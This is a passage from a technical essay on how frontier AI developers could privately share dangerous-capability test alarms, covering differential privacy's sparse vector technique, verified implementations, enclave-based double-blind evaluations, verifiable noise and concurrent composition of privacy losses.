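For the original 25 tests, A can do better than either method if the protected unit is one item's result and no item appears in two tests. Changing one result then changes only one of the 25 counts. Chen and Machanavajjhala state the relevant rule, called parallel composition: when private mechanisms work on separate parts of a dataset, their total ε is only the largest ε among them. A can therefore add Laplace noise of scale 1 to every count, compare each noisy count with 120 in private, and publish 25 one-word answers at a total ε of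 1. This method needs no cutoff or noisy threshold. Its noise has a standard deviation of 1.4 items, against 7.6 for the best sparse vector version at a cutoff of 3. A model that passed 118 items would set off a false alarm about 7% of the time, compared with about a third under AboveThreshold (own calculations).

A should store the noisy counts and reuse them when a question is repeated. *Modular Verification of Differential Privacy in Probabilistic Higher-Order Separation Logic* (Haselwarter, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a common way to save budget, since repeating an old noisy answer uses none. A can also answer questions about other thresholds from the stored counts. But B could then narrow down each noisy count by trying one threshold after another, so A would in effect have published its approximate scores, even though every item's result stayed protected.

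The sparse vector technique is still useful for questions that overlap in ways A cannot list beforehand, such as B's follow-ups about subsets that cut across several tests. It is also useful if the protected unit is a training record, because one record could shift all 25 scores and parallel composition would no longer apply. Even then, the exponential mechanism is the better choice for a fixed list of tests.

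### What computer-checked proofs can rule out

Defenders of the technique can reply that these errors are now well understood and that software can detect them. Older verification tools could not handle the technique because they added up the privacy loss of each step, and the number of steps has no limit. *Proving Differential Privacy via Probabilistic Couplings* (2016) introduced proof rules that go beyond such addition and used them to prove the technique private.

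The developers also would not have to extend SampCert's proof to adaptive questions themselves, because two other projects have modelled the interaction between questioner and mechanism. *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* covers only a fixed list of questions because the SampCert team wanted to avoid modelling that interaction. *Advanced Probabilistic Couplings for Differential Privacy* (2016) proved a variant that reports which values fall between two thresholds, for questions chosen by an adversary, and checked the proof with a program called EasyCrypt. Haselwarter and colleagues' proof, checked with another program, Rocq, is closer to the developers' case. In their AboveThreshold, a separate component supplies the questions one at a time, and the mechanism evaluates each only when its turn comes. They also prove a version that allows several alarms.

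Other tools check a program that someone else has written. With *LightDP* (Zhang and Kifer, 2016), the programmer states how the noise would have to change on a neighbouring dataset to give the same answers. For the sparse vector technique, the programmer needs only two lines to state these changes, which are the shifts of 1 and 2 from the earlier proof. The tool then helps to work out the total privacy loss. *Proving Differential Privacy with Shadow Execution* (2019) reports a similar result for a later tool, though the user still had to supply one step of the proof by hand.

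DPCheck, which Zhang, Roth and colleagues introduced in *Testing Differential Privacy with Dual Interpreters* (2020), needs no such hints. It runs a program many times and tries to construct a small privacy proof for each run. It accepted correct versions of all the standard test algorithms and rejected faulty ones, including some that experts had published. Aaron Roth, who wrote the 2011 lecture notes, helped design it. Because DPCheck is a tester, it can accept a faulty program by chance, but the probability of this falls quickly as the number of runs grows. It also assumes that the programmer is honest, which is reasonable here because A is protecting its own data.

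AI developers might prefer to have their own models check the algorithm. In *DPrivBench*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked language models whether algorithms met their stated privacy guarantees. The strongest models did well on textbook mechanisms, but none was consistently good on 125 questions about advanced algorithms, eight of which were about the sparse vector technique. Newer models have since overtaken those tested, which included GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the result is weak evidence about what a developer could do now.

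### Faults in the surrounding code

A proof of the algorithm does not cover the code that feeds it data and tracks its privacy budget. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, audited 12 open-source privacy libraries and found 13 violations of their guarantees. They stopped at the first bug in each implementation, so there may be more. In their account, most violations come from how programmers connect the basic mechanisms rather than from the mechanisms themselves. For example, programmers underestimate sensitivity or add up the budget wrongly.

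A's system could make such errors in many ways. If one item appears in both a virology test and a general biology test, a question about the total number of items passed across both has sensitivity 2, so noise set for sensitivity 1 is half as large as it should be. If the server crashes and restarts with new threshold noise, A has begun a second run and must count it against the privacy budget, even if the questions continue from where they stopped.

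Cebere and colleagues built a tool to catch this type of fault. It runs the program on one dataset and records the output of every noise mechanism. It then runs the program on a neighbouring dataset but forces the mechanisms to repeat the recorded outputs. Any other difference between the runs means private data has leaked into code that should not depend on it. The tool also compares the values that enter each mechanism and raises an error if they differ by more than the declared sensitivity. It would catch the shared virology item if the test data included a pair of datasets that differed in that item's result.

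For the accounting, A could use a privacy filter, a component that tracks the remaining budget and blocks any computation that would exceed it. Haselwarter and colleagues proved such a filter correct, but it works only if the privacy loss stated for each mechanism is accurate. Lee and Clifton's version, with a stated loss of 1 and an actual loss of 4.75, would pass through it.

Cebere and colleagues note that few organisations use formal verification languages, which are hard to learn and to fit into existing software. The proof by Haselwarter and colleagues applies to programs in a small research language, so A would have to translate its code into that language or trust that its code matches the verified program. Verification therefore addresses the faulty algorithms of 2011 to 2015 better than the bugs of 2026.

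The way a computer generates random noise can also weaken the privacy guarantee. Lyu and colleagues proved their version private for Laplace noise that can take any real value, but computers normally use floating-point numbers, which can represent only some of those values. Adding noise to 118 may therefore give a different set of possible results from adding noise to 119, so the last digits of a published noisy count can reveal the true count. *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* reports that this has led to serious privacy breaches, and provides proven methods for drawing whole-number noise instead. A could use those methods directly, because counts of passed items are already whole numbers. One-word answers are less exposed to this attack because they hide the last digits, which gives A a further reason not to publish the noisy count with the alarm. Whole-number noise does not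 remove timing leaks, however, because a proof about the probabilities of the answers does not cover how long the computer takes to produce them.

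## The view that enclaves and contracts serve better than noise

On the third view, developers should seal off the model weights, training data and test items, then share exact results under a contract. Companies have already signed a contract of roughly this kind and tried out enclave hardware, so there are working examples as well as theory to support this view.

### The agreements developers have signed

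In March 2025, every member of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information with the other members. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it covers weaknesses in models (such as ways around their safeguards), threats (such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model) and "capabilities of concern", meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum's examples include biological weapons, cyberattack and model autonomy. A crossing on one of A's tests would fit that last category, so the five developers could report it without a new kind of agreement.

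It is less clear that companies tell each other about crossings. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members had shared information of the kinds covered. But the concrete examples in the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* are security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) and safety protocols, not test results.

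The agreement also limits what recipients may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, such as improving evaluations and safeguards, all of which must serve safety or security. B therefore may not use an alarm from A to bring forward a rival product. Noise can't impose this limit, because differential privacy restricts only what B can infer about A's data from an "above", not what B does with the alarm.

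The weakness is that A could rarely tell whether B had broken the rule. The Forum calls information sharing "heavily trust-dependent" and warns that its value falls quickly if members fear penalties, legal liability or a competitive disadvantage. Because the agreement is voluntary, A can also keep quiet about a crossing.

Newer arrangements do not seem to add a duty to report an alarm crossing. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it was working on a standards body with Google and Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The three companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes plans for the body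 to set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying auditors, with its enforcement powers still undecided. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李) adds that the organisers were still debating whether the body should test models itself. None of these accounts mentions a duty to share results with rivals, and the body does not appear to have launched by early December.

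That month, the six companies that had signed a White House accord on AI agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists this pledge with four others. All five are voluntary, and none requires a company to tell competitors how its models performed.

### Why a promise does not protect the tests

Contracts work less well when developers want to run each other's tests. Bucknall and colleagues state their mutual privacy problem with sets. Write P_M and P_E for what the model's owner M and the evaluator E want to keep private, and R_M and R_E for what each needs from the other. The problem arises if

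P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅.

Suppose B has written a cyberattack test and wants to run it on A's model. To measure the model's full ability, B needs a version without safeguards, and A tightly restricts access to that version. A wants to be sure that B stays within agreed limits, but watching B's activity could expose the test items. B would also need assurance that the reported result is accurate. Bucknall and colleagues count such assurances as information too.

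Evaluators usually reach a company's model through an interface that sends their prompts to the company's servers, where the company could read every item. Some developers offer to retain no data, but Bucknall and colleagues say it is unclear whether an evaluator could verify this. They point out that OpenAI's o3 model was tested only on the "semi-private" version of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, because the benchmark's makers did not want to expose the fully private items.

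One remedy is for all five developers to hire the same neutral auditor, who could read the exact scores and tell each developer only about the crossings, without noise or special hardware. Bucknall and colleagues expect this to be politically difficult, because companies would have to give up some control over the evaluation. The auditor would also hold the secrets of five competitors, so one leak or one dishonest employee could expose them all. Special hardware might be able to report the crossings without anyone seeing the secrets.

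### How an enclave runs a double-blind test

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to run one organisation's private test on another's private model. The method relies on a processor with secret numbers burned in by the manufacturer. The chip encrypts everything in its working memory with a temporary key, so the cloud company that owns the machine can't read the contents.

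The chip also produces an attestation, which is a signed fingerprint of all the software it is running. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check that the signature came from a genuine chip. A and B can compare the fingerprint with one they compute themselves from published source code. This comparison works only if the same source code always produces exactly the same program, a property called a reproducible build.

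A test of A's model with B's items would go as follows:

1. A and B agree on the test, and one of them rents an enclave from a cloud company. The party that rents it can switch it off but has no other special power over it.
2. Each party requests the attestation and checks the fingerprint. Each also supplies a random number that the signed report must contain, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new.
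3. A uploads its model and the code that runs it. B uploads its test items and scoring code. Either party can black out parts of its code.
4. Each party reviews the code that the other has left visible. Software in the enclave checks that the blacked-out parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
5. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and sends the result to one or both of them, as they agreed beforehand. It then shuts down and its memory key disappears.

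Code can be a trade secret too. The list of approved functions lets A hide the order in which its model multiplies and adds numbers, while B can still confirm that every hidden step is arithmetic and none opens a network connection.

With these checks, A and B do not have to trust each other or the cloud company, but they must still trust that the cloud company and the chip's manufacturer will not collude, that the chip's secrets will not leak, and that the software they approved has no security hole.

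### The trial on a Google model

Trask and colleagues, who include staff from Google and the non-profit OpenMined, tried this on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google DeepMind model from 2025. AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, tested the model with prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts, which no model had processed before, covered subjects such as biological and nuclear hazards, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with private prompts designed to draw out content harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the responses.

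This went well beyond a 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute. That trial involved nothing secret, because it ran GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, on five rows of a public biology dataset.

Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at under 5%, a figure they take from a 2023 NVIDIA article rather than from their own test. They think the main burden is now the time people spend on legal agreements and code review.

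They also admit several gaps. Rebuilding Gemini from open-source components alone would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI accepted some code that it could not inspect or check against the approved list. Outsiders could not reproduce the exact builds of the enclave's operating system. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

All three gaps required AVERI to trust Google, which owned the model, ran the cloud and took part in the verification. An auditor that works with Google might accept this, but a competitor probably would not. The five developers could rent their enclave from a company outside the group, but that might not be easy, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which run the largest clouds, are all members of the Forum.

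AVERI's staff also saw more than a score, because they decrypted the model's answers and graded them. A developer would hardly let a rival read hundreds of answers about virology or software attacks from an unreleased model, so the five would need automatic scoring inside the enclave. They would also need far more hardware. The AVERI test used one NVIDIA H100 chip. Trask and colleagues note that leading models are growing beyond trillions of parameters and will need clusters of enclaves, which the team has not yet tried.

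### What a series of exact results gives away

Even a perfect enclave protects only the data inside it, and its outputs can still reveal that data. Suppose A lets B request exact scores. B asks how many items A's model passed on the virology test, and then how many it passed on the same test without item 57. By subtracting, B learns for certain whether the model passed item 57, even though the hardware worked and both parties approved the code. If A reports only whether a score is above a threshold, without noise, B learns less from each answer but can still find the score by moving the threshold until the answer changes.

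A can defend itself by refusing requests, because B's code can't run until A approves it. A could approve only one comparison with the threshold of 120 on each of the 25 tests. B would then receive 25 yes-or-no answers for each version of the model, which can carry at most 25 bits of information about A's secrets, however B designed the tests (own reasoning).

This falls short of differential privacy, because an exact answer can still expose one item's result to someone who knows all the others. But probably no one outside A would know them, at least until A releases the model and others can test it themselves. Until then, the developers may not need that much protection.

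Exact answers have considerable advantages for a fixed list of questions. A model that passed 118 items would never set off a false alarm, whereas it often would under AboveThreshold. The case for noise is stronger when B chooses follow-up questions based on earlier answers. The privacy budget then gives A a running total of how much the answers reveal together, which A would lack when judging each new question under exact answers.

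### Whether partners can trust the noise

If B discovers that an exact answer was wrong, it knows that A made a mistake or lied, whereas a noisy answer can be wrong because of the noise alone. Biswas and Cormode (2022), in *Verifiable Differential Privacy*, call noise a possible "smokescreen" for a dishonest data holder. They imagine a vote on pizza toppings in which the organiser wants pineapple to win, leaves out some votes for other toppings and blames any discrepancy on the noise. Nobody can check the excuse, because revealing the noise would also reveal the true count.

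Developer A could do the same. Suppose its model passed 131 items, so that AboveThreshold at ε = 1 would answer "above" 96% of the time. If A runs the software on its own machines, it can repeat the run in private until it gets "below", which takes about 24 attempts on average (own calculation). B sees only the final answer and can't tell how many runs came before it. A could also report the "above" and suggest that it was due to chance. Its partners couldn't dismiss this, because a model safely below the threshold sometimes gets an "above" too.

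An honest engineer trying to help could also do damage by repeating the run whenever the noise produced an answer they knew was wrong. The published answers would then be exact, and A would lose its privacy guarantee.

B can't solve the problem by choosing the random numbers itself. *Trust but Verify* (2021), a proposal for sharing transport data, rejects this option because anyone who knows the random numbers can recover the true answer from the noisy one.

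Biswas and Cormode's solution is for A and B to create the noise together, so that neither controls it and only A knows it:

1. A picks a long list of secret bits, each 0 or 1, and sends B a commitment to each one. A commitment works like a sealed envelope, since B can't see inside and A can't change the contents.
2. A and B toss a fair public coin for each bit. They do this by each committing to a random number, revealing both numbers and combining them, which gives a fair result if at least one of them is honest.
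3. Wherever the coin comes up heads, A must flip its bit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0.
4. A adds all the final bits to its true count and publishes the total. B can check the total against the commitments without opening any single one.

The coins stop A from steering the noise, and B can't subtract the noise because it never sees the original bits. But the result is less accurate. By the formula that Biswas and Cormode use, ε = 1 with δ at one in a million requires about 1,450 coins. Their noise has a standard deviation of 19 items, compared with 1.4 for ordinary Laplace noise at the same ε (own calculation).

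Their method covers counts, and the developers would have to extend it to noisy comparisons. *Verifiable Exponential Mechanism for Median Estimation* (Kwon, 2025) offers a similar kind of proof for the exponential mechanism but applies it to finding a dataset's median. Using it to pick out A's highest scores would take further work.

Biswas and Cormode also prove that if both sides had unlimited computing power, no scheme for checkable noise could both stop A from cheating and stop B from learning A's secrets. AboveThreshold on its own protects A no matter how much computing power B has. To make the noise checkable, A would have to give up part of that guarantee, or B would have to accept a weaker check.

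A more practical worry for the developers is that the proof starts from a count that A supplies. If A tested a weaker version of its model or invented the count, the answer would be false even with correctly generated noise.

### Running the threshold mechanism inside an enclave

An enclave could prevent false counts because it would run the test itself. The five developers would publish the source code of a threshold mechanism and check its fingerprint. A would upload its model, and B would upload its test. The enclave would count the passes, draw the noise and answer B's questions until the privacy budget ran out.

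This would largely meet both objections. The budget would limit what a series of answers could reveal, and A could no longer choose its noise or repeat a run that it disliked. The enclave could run the version of the sparse vector technique in *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy*, and the developers could confirm that it was running that code unmodified. However, a fingerprint only identifies the code, so Lee and Clifton's faulty version would also get a valid signature.

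A could still say that an alarm might be false, and it would sometimes be right, because honestly added noise also causes false alarms, but its partners would know how often to expect them. A could also upload a weaker model than the one it plans to release. Bucknall and colleagues note that owners have a commercial motive to swap versions. They suggest that cryptography may eventually let evaluators confirm that the tested and released versions match. That would not help with an early warning, because A may not yet have released a version to compare with the tested one.

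A threshold service would have to run for months and keep a record, even across restarts, of how much of the budget it had used, whereas the enclave in a double-blind test produces a result and shuts down for good. The enclave would store this record outside the chip, encrypted so that nobody could read or alter it, but whoever controls the machine could still give the enclave an old copy. *MammothDP* (2026) describes this attack. The attacker asks a question, and the enclave answers and saves a record of the reduced budget. The attacker then supplies the previous record, and the enclave treats the used budget as available again.

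Either side could exploit this. If A controlled the machine and saw the answers first, it could go back to an earlier record after every "above" and pass on only a "below". If B controlled the machine, it could ask the same question repeatedly with fresh noise each time. At ε = 1, B would hear "above" about 34% of the time if the true count was 118 and 42% of the time if it was 119, so a thousand repeats would be more than enough to distinguish them (own calculation).

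*Elephants Do Not Forget* (Jin, 2024) shows that such attacks can reconstruct secret data even when the privacy software runs inside an enclave. Jin proposes that a network of other enclaves track the latest record, so that the main enclave can detect an old copy. Jin proves that an attacker would then learn no more than from a trusted data holder, and that the system can restart from a correct record after a crash. The five developers could each run one of the record-keeping enclaves, which would make it much harder for any single company to reset the budget (own suggestion).

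Jin also warns of fork attacks, in which an attacker starts several copies of the enclave from the same record and spends the full budget in each. The developers could cause the same failure by accident. If A set up a separate enclave with a budget of ε = 1 for each of its four partners, and the partners compared answers, the total privacy loss could reach ε = 4.

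## When several developers ask at once and retrain on the answers

The total of ε = 4 for A's four separate enclaves assumes that the privacy losses still sum when the partners share answers between questions. Vadhan and Wang (2021) were the first to study this for differential privacy, in *Concurrent Composition of Differential Privacy*. In concurrent composition, as they called it, a questioner switches back and forth between several running mechanisms.

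Suppose A opens one session for B and another for C, each running AboveThreshold at ε = 1 on the same test results. If B finished before C began, the older theorems would apply. B's answers would already be fixed, and the guarantee for C's session would hold for each possible set of them. Now suppose B asks a question, C asks one, and B picks its next question after hearing the answer C received. The guarantee for B's session covers only questioners who know A's data through that session alone, and B has now also learned from C's. Vadhan and Zhang (2022), in *Concurrent Composition Theorems for Differential Privacy*, use two interleaved sparse vector sessions to show where the older argument fails. The questioning strategy in each session is no longer fixed, because it depends on answers that the other session computed from the same data.

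A can't get round this by treating every answer as a separate small mechanism, because the total privacy loss would then grow with the number of questions, which the sparse vector technique is designed to prevent. As a precedent for trouble, Vadhan and Wang recall that some zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone of a statement without revealing anything else, lose that property when one prover takes part in several at once.

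### Why the losses still add up

For pure differential privacy, the earlier argument about paths through a tree can be extended to several sessions (own derivation). Take any complete record of the questions and answers in both sessions. The two sessions draw their noise independently, so for questioners with fixed strategies the probability of the record is a product:

Pr[record] = Pr[B's answers, given B's questions] × Pr[C's answers, given C's questions].

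The questions in a given record are the same whether A holds S or its neighbour S′. Switching from S to S′ therefore multiplies each factor by at most e^ε, and the product by at most e^(2ε). For four sessions at ε = 1, the limit is e⁴, or about 55. Someone who starts at even odds about item 57 could become 98% sure after four sessions, compared with 73% after one (own calculation).

Vadhan and Wang proved a stronger result by reducing each session to a single noisy bit. Let the bit b record whether A holds S or S′. A procedure called randomised response outputs b with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 73% at ε = 1, and otherwise outputs the opposite bit. They showed that a machine given S, S′ and this output, but not b itself, can imitate the whole session perfectly, however the questioner behaves.

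A short calculation shows why such a machine can exist (own derivation). Write P for the probability that the session gives a certain series of answers to certain questions on S, and P′ for the same probability on S′. Define two imaginary sessions with probabilities

N = (e^ε P − P′)/(e^ε − 1) and N′ = (e^ε P′ − P)/(e^ε − 1).

Neither N nor N′ is ever negative, because pure differential privacy keeps P and P′ within a factor of e^ε of each other. Running N with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and N′ otherwise gives exactly P, and swapping the two probabilities gives exactly P′. One noisy bit is therefore enough to choose between the imaginary sessions, and the machine never uses A's data again.

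With four sessions, the machine uses four noisy bits and can draw them all before anyone asks a question. Everything after that is post-processing, so the order of the questions can't affect the privacy loss. Any rule for adding up the losses of one-answer mechanisms therefore works for interleaved sessions too, including the tighter rules that accept a small δ. The tighter rules don't help with four sessions at ε = 1, but they do help with many sessions at a small ε. If A ran 100 sessions at ε = 0.1 over several years, simple addition would give a total ε of 10, while the standard tighter rule gives about 6.3 with δ at one in a million (own calculation).

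The result was weaker for sessions that themselves have a δ above zero. Vadhan and Wang could show only that k sessions at (ε, δ) have a total δ of at most

δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

For four sessions at ε = 1 this is 31 times δ, compared with 4 times δ for sequential sessions (own calculation). In 2022, two papers independently showed that simultaneous sessions have the same guarantee as sequential ones. *Composition Theorems for Interactive Differential Privacy* (Lyu, 2022) extended the noisy-bit simulation to approximate differential privacy. (This is not the Lyu who led the comparison of six sparse vector versions.) Vadhan and Zhang used a more general definition of privacy, based on how well an observer can trade false alarms against missed detections when guessing which dataset A holds.

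Vadhan and Zhang withdrew a further claim, about a related measure called Rényi differential privacy, after learning that their proof was wrong. Lyu's paper gave a correct proof, but the developers don't need that result. Lyu also assumes that a session has only finitely many possible questions and answers, which is true of sessions that answer "above" or "below" about a finite set of test items.

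Lyu's theorem also removes a doubt about combining the most accurate version of the technique with other mechanisms. The textbook version redraws its threshold noise after each alarm, so an analyst can split it into separate short runs and add their privacy losses to those of other mechanisms. The most accurate version draws its threshold noise only once and can't be split this way, and Lyu suggests that the doubt may have kept people from using it. A can now run it alongside any other mechanism and count it as one mechanism with one ε.

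### Private sessions or one shared session

Lyu applies the theorem to a data centre whose analysts each have a privacy quota. Even if the analysts collude and coordinate their questions, they can't extract more than the composition rules allow for their combined quotas. A's total loss from four private sessions therefore stays at 4 even if the partners pool their answers. If A instead runs one session and broadcasts every answer to all four partners, its loss is 1, because forwarding an answer is post-processing.

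A could also hold the total at 1 in both cases and compare the noise. The table shows this comparison, using the best budget split for questions that only count passed items (own calculations from the formulas in the six-version comparison).

| Arrangement, total ε = 1 | Alarms before it stops | Combined noise, in items |
|---|---|---|
| Four private sessions at ε = 0.25 | One for each partner | 16.0 |
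| One shared session | One, heard by all | 4.0 |
| One shared session | Four, heard by all | 9.3 |

The shared session is better even if it allows four alarms. Its advantage is largest when the partners care about the same crossing, because four private sessions would each use up their only alarm to report it. Two private sessions with ε = 1 each would also contradict each other about 45% of the time on a model that passed 118 items (own calculation), with one returning "above" and the other "below", and the partners would have to work out which to believe.

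One drawback of sharing is that all the partners see each other's questions. Another is that they share the cutoff, so B could use up the remaining alarms on slight variations of a question already answered "above", and D would then get no answer about virology. The group would need a rule for dividing the alarms, but that is easier to agree on than a fourfold increase in noise.

A may not know in advance how many sessions it will open or how accurate each should be. After an alarm on software flaws, it may want to use more of its privacy budget on follow-up questions. *Concurrent Composition for Interactive Differential Privacy with Adaptive Privacy-Loss Parameters* (Haney, Shoemate and colleagues, 2023) proves that the privacy filters mentioned earlier still work in this setting. Suppose A sets a total of ε = 3. It opens a shared session at ε = 1, and after the alarm it opens another at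 ε = 1.5 while the first is still running. When C asks for a third at ε = 1, the filter blocks the request because the total would reach 3.5. If A would rather track the total than fix it at the start, it can use an odometer, which reports an upper limit on the privacy loss so far.

The filter has to use a rule that holds even when the questioner picks each session's budget, ε, after seeing earlier answers. Adding up the ε values works, but the older √k rule can fail in this case.

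A session that ends without an alarm still counts at its full ε, because reclaiming any of it would make the loss depend on the session's output. In *Adaptive Privacy Composition for Accuracy-first Mechanisms*, Rogers, Samorodnitsky and colleagues (2023) warn that mechanisms with no loss limit fixed in advance do not combine in the ordinary way, and they build a special filter for them. Before reclaiming any ε, A would need such a filter and a proof that it covers threshold sessions.

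### Data that changes during the session

All these theorems assume that A's data doesn't change during a session. But a developer that hears about a rival's crossing may want to act on it. Suppose D learns of A's alarm on software flaws, removes exploit code from its training data and retrains. D's count on the attack test falls from 124 to 90 while E is halfway through a session on D's results. E's next question may depend on D's earlier answers, D's new results depend on A's answers, and A may retrain after hearing from D.

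Henzinger, Safavi and Vadhan (2024), in *Concurrent Composition for Differentially Private Continual Mechanisms*, gave the first general treatment of this situation. Their continual mechanism starts with no data at all. Every message it receives is either a question or an update to the data, and the two can arrive in any order. They define its privacy through a game:

1. The adversary writes each message as a pair. The two halves of a question must be identical. The two halves of an update may differ, so that item 57 is a pass in one and a fail in the other.
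2. A verifier looks at all the pairs so far. It stops the game unless the series of first halves and the series of second halves are neighbours.
3. An identifier holds a secret bit. Depending on the bit, it passes on either the first half of every pair or the second half of every pair.
4. The mechanism answers. The adversary reads the answer and writes the next pair.

The mechanism is (ε, δ)-differentially private if everything the adversary sees satisfies the usual inequality between the two values of the secret bit. The verifier and the identifier are only needed to state the definition, so D wouldn't have to build them.

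In this game the adversary chooses every update. D's rivals have less power, because they can influence D's retraining through the alarms they raise but can't choose D's new test results. A guarantee that holds against this adversary therefore also holds against the rivals.

AboveThreshold with Laplace noise fits the definition if the two series of updates never make any count differ by more than 1 (own reasoning). The earlier proof raised the noisy threshold by 1 to cover all the "below" answers. That step works just as well if the counts move between questions, because it compares the two possible counts at the moment of each question and never compares today's count with last month's. D can therefore keep one run open across several versions of its model. Over ten versions without an alarm, a training record that stayed in the corpus throughout would lose ε = 1 in total, against 10 if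 D started a new run for each version. (This assumes that D has set the noise for the amount by which one record can move a count, which is a harder problem.)

Henzinger and colleagues proved that continual mechanisms combine under the same rules as one-answer mechanisms if the group fixes the list of ε and δ values in advance. A separate theorem uses a filter to cover values chosen along the way. The results allow for feedback loops, in which the updates to each of two mechanisms depend on the other's answers.

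They also help with a problem left over from the single-data-holder case, where other developers' answers were harmless to A only if they did not depend on A's protected data. If D learned about A only through A's broadcast answers, then D's retraining is post-processing of those answers, and nothing D later tells E adds to A's privacy loss. But if D trained on text generated by A's public model, or bought a dataset that A also uses, D's scores would depend on A's training data in a way that A's privacy budget does not cover (own reasoning).

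Developers could easily break one condition without noticing. D will usually use its exact scores to decide whether to retrain. Suppose it retrains whenever the attack score reaches 120. If the result on item 57 determines whether the score is 119 or 120, D keeps its model in one case, and in the other it trains a new one that gives different results on perhaps 40 items. The two series of updates are then no longer neighbours, and the verifier would stop the game. D could still claim protection for the result on item 57 with all later results held fixed, but the guarantee would not cover the consequences of that result, which here include a new model.

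### When small failure probabilities accumulate

Adding up the privacy losses of every mechanism in the group would overstate the total for a record that most of them never use. Five developers that each ran a separate service for each of 25 tests on eight successive models would have 1,000 services. If a record affects only one service, the group would want to count only that service's loss. Parallel composition allows this for mechanisms that give one answer, and Henzinger and colleagues proved that it also holds for interactive sessions on unchanging data. If changing the record can change the data in at most k sessions, the total loss is the same as for k sessions, however many others exist.

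Once the data can change, the rule fails for mechanisms with δ above zero. Henzinger and colleagues' counterexample uses a mechanism that answers any first message with "broken" with probability δ₀ and "working" otherwise. It then repeats its second message in full if it is broken, and reveals nothing about that message if it is working. A single copy is private with ε = 0 and δ = δ₀, because it exposes its data only if it breaks.

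The adversary opens ℓ copies and sends each the same harmless first message. It then waits for a copy that reports itself broken, and sends the sensitive update to that copy alone. Only one of the ℓ mechanisms ever receives differing data, so parallel composition would put the total δ at δ₀. But the adversary succeeds whenever at least one copy breaks, which happens with probability

δ = 1 − (1 − δ₀)^ℓ.

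With δ₀ at one in a million and ℓ = 1,000, the failure probability is about 0.001 (own calculation). That is a thousand times what the group would have claimed, and as large as if the sensitive data had gone into every service.

Pure mechanisms escape because no answer of theirs can signal that the protection has failed. Let h be the conversation with one service before any differing data arrives, and let t be the rest. Both versions of the data are identical up to that point, so h has the same probability, Pr[h], under each. Dividing the privacy inequality for the whole conversation by Pr[h] gives

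Pr[t | h] ≤ e^ε · Pr′[t | h] + δ/Pr[h],

where Pr′ is the probability under the other version (own derivation). If δ is zero, the last term vanishes, and the service is as private after any opening as it was at the start. If δ is above zero and h is a rare opening with probability δ, the last term equals 1 and the inequality promises nothing. The adversary in the counterexample looks for exactly such an opening.

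AboveThreshold with Laplace noise satisfies pure differential privacy (δ = 0), as does the version that allows c alarms with a single draw of threshold noise. The group can therefore run any number of these mechanisms on changing data and, for each record, count only the privacy losses from runs that use it. It can also add up those losses with a tighter rule that introduces a small δ, because this accounting can fail only when the individual mechanisms have a δ of their own. The algorithm that deletes records after k contributions has such a δ, so a group that chose it to avoid a cutoff would lose this protection.

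The counterexample is contrived, and no company would deploy a service whose output reveals that it has failed. In the developers' case, an attacker would also have to steer a sensitive record into a chosen corpus after seeing that service's answers. Anyone can publish a web page and hope that a crawler collects it, but the attack would be slow and unlikely to succeed. Still, the group can't quote the smaller δ without checking its mechanisms.

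Two small changes would each fix this. The first is to lower δ₀. Henzinger and colleagues proved that the total δ never exceeds the figure for all the mechanisms combined, so the group could set δ₀ at one in a billion and keep the total for 1,000 services at about one in a million. Where the noise grows with the square root of log(1/δ), as it often does, this needs about 22% more noise (own calculation). The second is to settle which records belong to a service before it gives its first answer. Henzinger and colleagues showed that the ordinary bound then holds again, even for approximate mechanisms. In practice, D would freeze the data behind each service and open a new service after retraining, which gives up the saving from a run that spans several versions.

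### One web page in several training sets

The five developers probably train on much of the same public text. Vadhan and Wang raised the question of concurrent access with such overlap in mind, since several organisations may hold data on the same people without coordinating their privacy budgets. In an example from Henzinger and colleagues, each patient may have records at up to k hospitals. The patient's privacy loss then accumulates across up to k mechanisms, even though each hospital stays within its own limit.

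A forum post that all five developers have collected is in the same position. If each developer runs one shared session at ε = 1, the post's total loss is 5, and someone who starts at even odds about one detail in it could become 99.3% sure. If each developer gives every partner a private session at ε = 1, there are 20 sessions and the total loss is 20, which protects almost nothing (own calculations). No developer's own accounts would show these totals, because each developer's odometer would read only 1 in the first case and 4 in the second.

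To keep the total for the post at ε = 1, each developer could use only 0.2, which would require five times as much noise. The group could relax this limit for data that fewer members hold, but only if it knew which data that was. Developers keep the contents of their training sets secret, so it is safest to assume that all five hold any public page. For text that only A has licensed, only A's sessions add to the total.

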